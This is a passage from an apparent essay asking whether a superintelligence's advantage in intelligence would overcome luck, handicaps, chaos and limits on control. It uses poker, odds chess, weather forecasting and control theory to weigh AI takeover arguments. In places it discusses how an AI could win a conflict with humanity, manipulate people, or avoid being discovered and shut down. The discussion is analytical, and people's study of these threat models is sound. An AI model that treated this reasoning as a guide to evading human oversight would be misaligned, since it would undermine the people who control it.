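People who played Ataraxos described it as uncannily lucky. It always seemed to have the pieces it needed in the right places, and its gambles seemed to pay off. A weaker player may find it hard to tell skill at handling uncertainty from luck.

### How luck hides an advantage

Poker players have the same difficulty, and we can work out how long it lasts. Take Pluribus's edge of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. Results over any particular 100 hands vary widely, and I will use the letter σ for their standard deviation, with an assumed value of 90 big blinds. After *n* blocks of 100 hands, the average profit is 4.8*n*, but the standard deviation has grown only to 90√*n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The average profit is therefore

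4.8*n* / (90√*n*) = 0.053√*n*

standard deviations above zero. For a 95% chance of being ahead, this has to reach 1.645, so *n* must be about 951. That is roughly 95,000 hands.

 In general, the number of blocks needed is (1.645σ / edge)², so halving the edge quadruples the number of hands.

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
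| 95,000 | 95% |

At 30 hands an hour, 95,000 hands would take over a year and a half of full-time play. Over an evening or even a month, the weaker player has a good chance of finishing ahead by luck. Pluribus played only 10,000 hands, so Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique that estimates the luck in each hand and subtracts it. Even with this correction, Pluribus's edge was just under two standard errors above zero. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which describes a public test for poker programs, notes that matches have had to run for weeks to give statistically significant results.

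The best programs now have much larger edges, at least over other programs. GTO Wizard's program beats Slumbot, the last winner of an annual computer poker competition that ended in 2018, by about 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *PokerSkill* (2026). With the same assumed standard deviation, a player with that edge needs only about 5,800 hands to have a 95% chance of being ahead. *PokerSkill* also reports that a general-purpose language model, given written strategy rules but no poker training, performed about as well against a leading program as some specialised systems.

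As with the slightly biased coin, an advantage that luck hides in one trial shows up over many. Those trials can all occur within a single contest. A full game of Stratego contains many decisions, and small advantages can add up before it ends. Barrage games are shorter and involve more bluffing, which probably helps explain why Ataraxos won them by a smaller margin. By the same reasoning, superior judgement should matter a good deal in a long campaign of many small engagements.

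Some games also have a maximum score, which limits a player's average no matter how many games they play. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the maximum is 25. Ataraxos averages 24.65 in the two-player version, so even a superintelligence could improve on that average by at most 0.35 points.

### Starting without a queen

Removing pieces makes resources scarce in chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14. Titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish 3549, which implies that titotal had about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game.

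Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. When it played without a knight, titotal never won.

The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full set of pieces and pawns is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, a lead of 30%. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. Exchanges also leave fewer pieces to set traps with.

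From this titotal argues that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, because some imbalance of resources will always be too great to overcome. That is clearly true at the extreme. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anybody, and no amount of intelligence changes that. But the experiment is a poor guide to how large the handicap must be, as commenters pointed out when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, under the title *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*

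Their main objection was that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply with the best ones. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every move as losing, so it has little reason to choose one that would confuse an amateur, whereas strong humans prefer such moves. One commenter said that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every game of a speed-chess series on Chess.com and still reached a rating of about 2500.

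In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is safe, but on average it gains nothing against an opponent who picks rock too often. Playing paper wins more against that opponent, but loses if the opponent expects it and switches to scissors. In chess, a player who starts without a queen has little to lose by taking a similar risk.

Developers connected with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, have built programs that do take it. Their first attempts used Leela's ordinary networks, which handled missing pieces badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the networks seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat such a version, which started without a knight, with six wins, two losses and two draws. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games. That December, the same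 handicap was not enough for Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara. He won only one of 14 games against the new network and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

The next table shows the specialised programs' results. A time control of 3+2 gives the human three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Leela usually takes a second or two per move, even in long games.

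| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Time control | Leela's wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, world no. 2 | 3+2 | 8–1–0 |
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15+10 | 14–2–2 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60+30 | 1–5–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | 3+2 | 7–5–2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 39–11–9 |
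| A rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90+30 | 18–8–5 |
| Its queen | Online players rated above 3000 at this speed | 1+0 | 338–50–58 |

The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), which describes the match as unofficial. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds programs, gave the Caruana, Benjamin and queen-odds scores in a forum discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He also gave the Nakamura score, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and added that Nakamura drew a one-minute match at queen odds and lost a fast match at knight odds by 14 to 2.

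Most of these were informal online games, and the people reporting them helped to build the programs. The 90+30 games were more controlled. Nineteen players met at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025, and most of them played on real boards, with prizes for wins and draws. Even with an extra rook, only people who played almost perfectly beat Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and that some players lost with 90 to 92%.

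Leela did much worse at rook odds when games were longer. Its results matched those of a player rated 2909 in fast games, but 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem report estimates that, with long time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela at rook odds and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If so, the world's best players should still beat Leela when it starts without a knight, if they have hours to think. Human players can make up for weaker play with extra time as well as extra material, but an opponent in a hurry would deny them that time.

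In a newer experiment, Leela played without its queen and its human opponent played without a knight, a handicap worth between a rook and a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed people an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won 20 to 14. He said practice against the queen-odds program had helped.

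Go players routinely use handicaps, letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. One LessWrong commenter estimated from experience that KataGo, a leading Go program, can give the best humans three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer added that it has had only a little training for handicap games. In some of its practice games, one side gets up to eight times as much computation as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to steer towards positions where its opponent is more likely to make mistakes, and the weaker side learns to keep things simple. As in chess, a large enough handicap would defeat any player.

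How much a handicap protects players also depends on their skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 Elo points to a player near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose the advantage. As a child, titotal regularly lost to their father when he played without his queen.

This matters for comparisons with a conflict between people and a superintelligence, because nobody knows how well people play that "game". One LessWrong commenter thinks we resemble a four-year-old playing a third game of chess, who still forgets half the rules. If so, humanity's advantage in resources might help little. Another replied that real actions have such uncertain effects that greater intelligence might help only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle. The chess results can't settle this,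 but they suggest that it is unwise to estimate a safe handicap from one program, since a better-designed one may need far fewer pieces to win.

### Learning the rules by acting

In all these games, the program starts with the rules or a simulator that applies them. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, released ARC-AGI-3, a test that provides neither.

The test consists of small game worlds. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The player has to try something, watch what changes, guess a rule and test the guess. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that finds a solution only after many extra actions earns little. People can solve all the game worlds.

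The best AI system scored 0.50% at the release. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which compares models like for like. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The difference suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in keeping track of earlier observations.

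Not knowing the rules is a form of epistemic uncertainty, and within six months AI systems had become much better at reducing it with few actions. But people designed these worlds to be solvable. Each action produces an immediate, visible result, and a player who gets stuck can start again. A biologist studying a disease gets slower results and may be unable to tell what caused them.

### What games leave out

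A chess player chooses from about 35 legal moves, which are fixed by the rules. In a war or a business, people invent new moves, recruit allies, lie about whether a contest is taking place, and sometimes change the rules. This probably favours the more intelligent side, as titotal accepts, because it is better able to find options others have missed. It also means a program can't search every possible reply, because no list of them exists.

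Practice is a bigger problem, because Ataraxos, like AlphaZero, needed a perfect simulator. At half an hour each, its 163 million practice games would have taken over 9,000 years, but the simulator ran them in a week. It could also reveal every hidden piece afterwards, so the program learned exactly where its guesses had gone wrong. A general may never find out what the enemy believed, and a company rarely learns what a rival would have paid. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator.

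Losing a game also has minor consequences. Ataraxos lost two of its 40 games at the world championship, and Leela lost five of its 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem. These are excellent results when a player loses only a point and the pieces are reset for the next game. But a player who wins 95% of the time is more likely than not to lose at least once in 14 attempts. If the first loss meant that people discovered a plan and shut the system down, the system could not try again using what it had learned.

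## How far ahead can complex systems be predicted?

A superintelligence that gets only one attempt at a plan needs to predict how the plan will turn out. In chess, it can calculate this from the rules. Some physical systems also follow fixed rules, but nobody can predict them far ahead because nobody knows their exact starting state.

### How small errors grow

Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02. The rule involves no chance, so anyone who knows the starting number exactly can work out every later one. But an error in the starting number doubles, on average, at every step. If the error begins at one part in a million, the forecast is worthless after about 20 steps, and measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends that to only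 about 30.

Chaotic systems in general behave like this. Suppose the initial error is δ and grows at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it is δe^(λ*t*). Suppose also that the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Halving the initial error δ adds (ln 2)/λ to the horizon, which is the time an error takes to double. Each extra bit of information about the starting state therefore extends the horizon by one doubling time. Predicting ten doubling times further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times more accurate, and predicting twenty further requires about a million times more accuracy.

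A superintelligence couldn't supply the missing digits by thinking harder, but it might improve forecasts by building better models. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the rules perfectly, whereas real forecasters use imperfect models, which add new errors as they run.

### Why pinball defeats prediction after a dozen bounces

Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, used a simplified game of pinball to show that a low limit can apply to any intelligence. The ball moves without friction among three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

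Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance *b* to one side of a disk's centre. It meets the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance d*b* away. It meets the surface at an angle that differs by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ). Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so their paths now diverge by 2dθ. By the time they have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

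2*L* dθ = 2*L* d*b*/(*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b*,

because cos θ is never greater than 1. With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom has then become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss the disk altogether.

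| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows. This limit looks too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone, an 80-gram ball could start with an error roughly ten million times smaller. But that would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces, and no real launcher comes close to atomic precision.

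Heninger suggests that a superintelligence might still predict the eighth bounce better than people can by designing sharper cameras or better-machined tables. Professional players score well without such predictions, mostly by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table.

### What stays predictable

If you start with a slightly wrong number, you can't predict the hundredth number in the sequence above. But for almost any starting number, about 20% of the sequence will lie below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Heninger and Johnson explain that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable in this way. A superintelligence might be better than people at working them out. An arcade owner can estimate the average score on a pinball machine without predicting the path of any ball. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January next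 year, but not the temperature there on a particular day.

Even the statistics can be unpredictable. Some chaotic systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. If a pinball table has a ridge down the middle and balls score twice as much on the left as on the right, you can't predict a ball's average score without knowing which side it will fall on. Other systems are non-stationary, and their pattern itself keeps changing unpredictably, as if somebody were moving the disks during play. Some regularities survive even then. For example, physicists can predict how the energy of a turbulent fluid is spread between large and small swirls. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find similar regularities that people have missed.

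### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured case. The estimate that useful forecasts can't extend beyond about two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), though people often credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, which would make them about seven times larger after two weeks. Later estimates are a little higher. A 2019 study found that making today's starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments with more detailed models have put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

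Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit is absolute. In the atmosphere, errors about small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors about large ones such as storms. Suppose that halving the initial error adds four days to the forecast, halving it again adds two, the next halving adds one, and so on. The total gain would never exceed eight days, however good the instruments became. The horizon formula has no such ceiling because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Lorenz later accepted that his simple 1969 model was too crude to estimate the limit.

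Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather records. They took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran GraphCast forward from it and compared the result with what had happened. Then they adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while lengthening the forecast. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases they adjusted the starting state to fit up to 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed some skill until day 33. The adjustments were typically no larger than ordinary uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

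Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state knowing the weather that followed, so these were not forecasts in the everyday sense. They showed that a starting state exists from which GraphCast tracks the real weather for about a month, but nobody knows how to find it in advance. They also ran GraphCast on a one-degree grid (about 110 km at the equator), which is too coarse to represent the small features whose errors worried Lorenz. Their results cover only large weather systems, and they suggest that these errors may have only a weak effect on such systems.

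The adjustments might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than made the starting states more accurate. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting only the starting state, so we can't tell from a close fit to past weather whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Next they adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The error reduction from the new starting states alone dropped to 31% for GraphCast but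 rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather.

Vonich and Hakim now say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much is overfitting, so the adjustments may match one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general. They are less sure that their 30-day results show a longer natural limit. The two-week figure is open to doubt, but nobody has yet beaten it by a large margin without hindsight. Doubling it would be very valuable to farmers and armies, but it still wouldn't make it possible to predict the weather on a given day next year.

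### Are people's lives predictable?

Nobody can apply the horizon formula to people, because nobody knows how fast errors grow or exactly what to measure. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, instead tested by experiment how well people's lives can be predicted. The organisers gave many research teams detailed survey data on thousands of American families, collected from a child's birth until age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers held back some of the answers to score the predictions. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used a handful of variables.

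So sophisticated methods found little in the surveys that a simple one had missed. This could mean that people's lives are inherently unpredictable, or that the surveys left out important factors. An eviction may depend on a landlord's debts, for instance, and the surveys didn't include landlords. More data would help only in the second case, and we can't tell from the challenge how much of the error came from each.

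Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is more hopeful about prediction. He cites research in which software used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. With more data and better methods, he argues, individual behaviour could become much more predictable. That seems plausible for stable traits and habits. Whether somebody will lose their home in six years is harder to predict, because it depends on other people and on future events.

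Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people by manipulating them. They admit that nobody knows how often tiny disturbances in neurons grow large enough to change what a person does. A manipulator also may not need such precision. Advertisers can increase sales without knowing what any one customer will do.

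### Does skill matter less over longer horizons?

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one, because they think superior information processing helps less the further ahead one forecasts. Longer forecasts take more skill and data, but they also leave more uncertainty that no skill can remove. Past the prediction horizon, guessing the historical average works as well as the best forecast. They think small initial differences greatly affect companies and countries, though they don't claim that either meets the mathematical definition of chaos.

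To apply the horizon formula, suppose that errors double every month and that a forecast is worthless once its error reaches 1. A human forecaster starts with an error of 1/16, and a superintelligence starts with an error one-thousandth as large.

| Months ahead | Human's error | Superintelligence's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | Worthless | 0.004 |
| 12 | Worthless | 0.26 |
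| 15 | Worthless | Worthless |

One month ahead, both forecasts are good enough for most purposes. From the fourth month until about the fourteenth, only the superintelligence has a useful forecast, and after that neither does. In this example, the superintelligence's advantage is greatest at intermediate distances. Barak and Edelman make a similar point, quoting the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to focus on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither too easy nor impossible. But ten months of extra foresight could decide a war that lasts a year, so Barak and Edelman's conclusion that AI won't take over depends on their assumption that a takeover would need plans that extend well beyond this zone.

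A reader commented under their essay that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that beats people, so it isn't enough to argue that such strategies usually fail. That is fair, but the AI would also have to recognise the right strategy before trying it. Another reader objected to treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Plans like Hamilton's can run for decades because mathematical facts don't change in the meantime. How far ahead we can predict something depends less on the number of years than on how many times errors double in that period, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

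Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016) also argued that unpredictability limits intelligence. As Sotala summarises their argument, looking further ahead vastly increases the number of possibilities, so a planner needs exponentially more resources to evaluate them. If ten different things could happen each month, there would be a trillion possible versions of the coming year. Noise also builds up in the planner's model. On this argument, extra intelligence has little value past a certain point.

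Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but sees no reason to assume that people are close to them. He also denies that better forecasts always need exponentially more detail. He cites an example from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a professor forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the switch from socialism to a free market. The professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and was right in many respects. Less expert forecasters could name only two of the factors and relied mostly on their political leanings. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised, and a later model could allow for the government's caution. This is a single success that Klein picked out afterwards, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts work. But it does show how a planner can group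 together possible years that differ only in unimportant ways, instead of examining a trillion of them separately.

Sotala adds that some of what follows a surprise can still be predicted. The best forecasters can't foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once it has happened, they can predict fairly well whether the United States will threaten the Taliban. An agent that updates its forecasts quickly could then gain an advantage, even if it was as surprised as everyone else.

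### How much predictable structure have people missed?

A common objection to the argument from chaos is that it would also rule out what people have already achieved. In its simplest form, the argument is that a superintelligence couldn't plan far ahead or achieve very much, because plans depend on predictions and much of the world is chaotic. But people live in the same world and have still built railways and landed on the Moon, so chaos alone can't show that a superintelligence would do no better than they have.

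That conclusion also depends on people having already found nearly all of the structure that makes the world predictable. Anyone who expects human science to keep advancing will find this hard to defend. Barak and Edelman need only a narrower premise, that little useful structure remains to be found in long-range strategy. This is more believable, but nobody has measured how much remains.

Weather forecasting shows that prediction can improve in a field where it once looked hopeless. Sotala points out that forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until they had modern meteorological theory. Their short-range forecasts have improved steadily since then. Heninger and Johnson guess that this steady progress comes from applying exponentially growing computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder, as the horizon formula would lead one to expect.

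In other fields, people may predict badly because they rarely find out whether they were right. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters but little among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn the result, while a clinical psychologist may never learn what became of a patient. An AI system that could study the later histories of a million patients might find patterns that no psychologist has had the chance to notice. If nobody had kept such records, the system would have to wait for results, as people do.

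Vonich and Hakim's work with GraphCast gives a small example of structure that people had missed. Averaged over all 732 starting times, their adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements also suggest that the standard reconstruction makes this circulation too weak. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the forecast error by only 1–2% over 30 days. Most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each day's weather, which Vonich and Hakim could find only by looking at what happened next.

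## Can an agent control what it cannot predict?

Heninger calculated that no forecaster could predict a pinball's path after a dozen bounces. He also claimed, more broadly, that you can't plan a strategy that works consistently if you can't predict what will happen. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and statistics, accepted the calculation but rejected the broader claim. He argued that an agent doesn't need to forecast a system that it can steer, avoid or replace with something easier.

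### How professionals play pinball

Heninger's own description of good players supports Branwen. A professional catches the ball on a flipper, which removes most of the accumulated error. She then aims for a high-scoring ramp that returns the ball to the flippers, and repeats this. The ball rarely enters the part of the table where bounces multiply errors, so she never has to predict twelve bounces. Branwen says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. Heninger finds this style of play boring, and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

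So a limit on predicting the ball is not a limit on the score. There may be a highest possible score, but we can't learn what it is from the calculation.

Branwen adds that someone who badly needed a high score would also look for ways to cheat. They might move the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine and switch on its operator mode, or pass off a photograph of somebody else's score. None of these tricks involves predicting a bounce. Similarly, nobody can forecast a particular hurricane years ahead, but a government could reduce the damage by ending subsidised insurance that encourages people to live on the coast.

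In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random is safe only if both players show their hands at the same time. The Ishikawa laboratory in Tokyo built a robot that wins without predicting the player's choice. It watches the human hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape too quickly for anyone to notice the delay.

### Holding an unstable system still

A rod balanced on its end soon falls over, because any small lean grows exponentially at first. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951 why the rod stays upright if a motor shakes its lower end up and down fast enough. The shaking alternately pushes the rod towards upright and away from it. The rod leans slightly more during the pushes towards upright, which gives them more leverage, so they win on average. For a light rod of length *L* with a weight at the top, this works if

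*aω* > √(2*gL*),

where *a* is how far the lower end moves from its middle position, *ω* is 2π times the number of shakes per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In other words, the lower end's top speed must be greater than the speed of an object dropped from the height of the rod. With a 20 cm rod and a movement of 1 cm each way, that takes about 32 shakes a second. The motor needs no information about which way the rod is leaning.

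Branwen's other example is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields for research on nuclear fusion. The plasma is highly chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without correction. The systems that hold it in place are very fast but not very intelligent. They still lose control of the plasma sometimes, and engineers took decades to get them to work this well.

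Even a small nudge can control a chaotic system if it comes at the right moment. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd demonstrate this in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* with a sequence like the one in the previous section. Each number *x* becomes *rx*(1 − *x*), with *r* set to 3.7825. If *x* were exactly (*r* − 1)/*r*, about 0.7356, it would never change, but near that value any error grows by a factor of about 1.78 at every step. The controller waits until the sequence happens to come within about 0.01 of this target, then changes *r* by seven times the remaining distance, an adjustment of at most about 2%. The error then shrinks to about 0.42 times its previous size at each step. The controller held the sequence near the target for a hundred steps, and the chaos returned as soon as Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller off.

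Branwen concludes that such systems are easy to influence because of the same sensitivity that makes them hard to predict. If a butterfly could cause a hurricane by flapping its wings, another flap somewhere could prevent one. But this only helps if you can tell which flap to make. The effect of a nudge from Touchette and Lloyd's controller is known one step ahead, whereas the effect of a flap on a hurricane weeks later is as hard to forecast as the hurricane. Anyone trying to control the weather would probably have to intervene nearer the time, with much more force.

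### Trading speed for accuracy or strength

Branwen argues that speed of correction, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. The horizon formula lets us work out the exchange rate. Suppose a controller leaves an error *r* each time it corrects a system, because it can't measure more accurately than that. If errors double every *d* seconds and the next correction comes *t* seconds later, the controller will then have to undo an error of

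*r* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

For a 20 cm rod without the shaking motor, a small lean doubles about every tenth of a second.

| Time between corrections | Measurement error | Lean to undo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1° | 2° |
| 0.3 seconds | 1° | 8° |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.25° | 2° |
| 0.5 seconds | 1° | 32° |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.06° | 2° |

A controller that corrects a balanced rod ten times a second can keep it upright with crude measurements and weak pushes. One that corrects it only twice a second needs measurements about 16 times more precise or pushes about 16 times stronger. This is why people can balance a broomstick on a fingertip but not a pencil, which falls too quickly for them to react.

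Thinking faster helps only if thinking causes the delay. An epidemic grows more slowly than a rod falls, but test results can lag behind it. If infections double every three days and results take a week, the outbreak is about five times larger when the results arrive than when people were tested. A superintelligence with the same data could estimate this growth, as epidemiologists do, but it would have to wait just as long to learn if its estimate was wrong.

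### Which forecasts are worth having?

An agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't need to predict very far ahead. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) studies this with a model of a decision-maker adapting to a changing world. In each period, the decision-maker picks a number and loses more the further it is from a moving target. Changing the number also costs money, and the cost grows with the square of the change, so one jump of ten units costs ten times as much as ten steps of one unit. This should make early warnings valuable, because they allow gradual change.

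Each period, the decision-maker also receives new forecasts of all the future targets. A period is the time between forecast updates, which might be a day for weather or three months for inflation. In Millner and Heyen's 2018 working paper, the decision-maker has a fixed total amount of forecasting accuracy to divide between near and distant periods. The best division puts most of it into the next one to four periods and very little into anything more than ten periods away. This holds even when changing course carries a large penalty and the distant future is much more uncertain than the near future. Distant events eventually become near ones, and the decision-maker can then use a good short-range forecast to correct an earlier mistake.

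The result doesn't apply to decisions that can't be changed later. In *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts*, the American Economic Association (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather is bad. The model also leaves out disasters that can't be recovered from, and it assumes that the decision-maker can't influence the target. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the whole world trying to limit it. Their work supports Branwen's view that flexible agents can manage without long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show how much of the world an agent could steer.

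It also helps people. In the earlier example with errors that doubled every month, the superintelligence could see about 14 months ahead and the human only about three. That extra foresight is worth much less if the human can easily change plans every month, but it keeps its full value in a contest where both sides must commit to a plan at the start.

### The limit on feedback

One reader of the pinball essay went further than Branwen and said that the difficulty of predicting something is unrelated to the difficulty of controlling it. A theorem by Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, shows that they are related. It can be written as

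ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Each term is a number of bits:

- H, the entropy, measures uncertainty about the system's state. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over all the states and *p* is the probability of each. For *n* equally likely states, this comes to log₂ *n*.
- ΔH_closed is the amount of uncertainty that a controller removes when it observes the system before acting.
- ΔH_open is the most that any one available action can remove when the controller acts blindly, starting from whichever set of probabilities suits that action best.
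- I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the state.

Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of eight cups arranged in a ring and numbered 1 to 8, so the uncertainty is three bits. The controller can move the marble forward by any number of cups. If it does this without looking, the marble is still equally likely to be in any cup, and the uncertainty is still three bits. Now suppose a one-bit sensor reports whether the marble is in cups 1–4 or cups 5–8. If it is in cups 5–8, the controller moves it forward four places, and otherwise leaves it alone. The marble is then equally likely to be in any of cups 1–4, which leaves two bits of uncertainty. The controller has removed one bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

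A superintelligence with the same sensor and moves could do no better with one reading, but it could take more readings. Moving the marble forward two places puts it somewhere in cups 3–6, and the sensor can then halve the possibilities again. Three readings are enough to get the marble into cup 1 every time. If the sensor were wrong 10% of the time, the first reading would provide only about 0.53 bits of information, and the controller could remove no more uncertainty than that.

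The phrase "whichever set of probabilities suits that action best" makes the limit looser than it first appears. Suppose the controller has two buttons instead of its earlier moves. Button A sends a marble from any of cups 1–4 to cup 1 and leaves the other cups alone. Button B sends a marble from any of cups 5–8 to cup 1, but moves one from cups 1–4 to the matching cup in 5–8. Pressing either button blindly removes one bit of uncertainty. If the one-bit sensor shows which button to press, the marble always ends up in cup 1, and all three bits disappear. That is two bits more than either button could remove blindly from the same start, although the sensor provides only one bit. The theorem still holds, because button A would remove two bits if the marble were known to be in cups 1–4, and the sensor's one bit raises the limit to three.

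For a chaotic system, the theorem sets a minimum rate of observation. If errors double at every step whichever nudge the controller chooses, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing, and more if errors grow faster. The lean of the 20 cm rod doubles ten times a second, so the minimum is about ten bits a second, and even a cheap camera supplies far more than that. A general also has plenty of data, but only information about the enemy's actual position and plans counts towards I, and the enemy is trying to hide it.

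### What an agent can do without looking

An action chosen without knowing a system's state can still be effective if it brings many starting points to the same end. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, so nobody has to know where it started. Friction turns the marble's motion into heat, which moves the uncertainty about its starting point into the tiny movements of the bowl's molecules, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. Similarly, with some friction, Kapitza's pendulum settles upright from a range of small starting leans.

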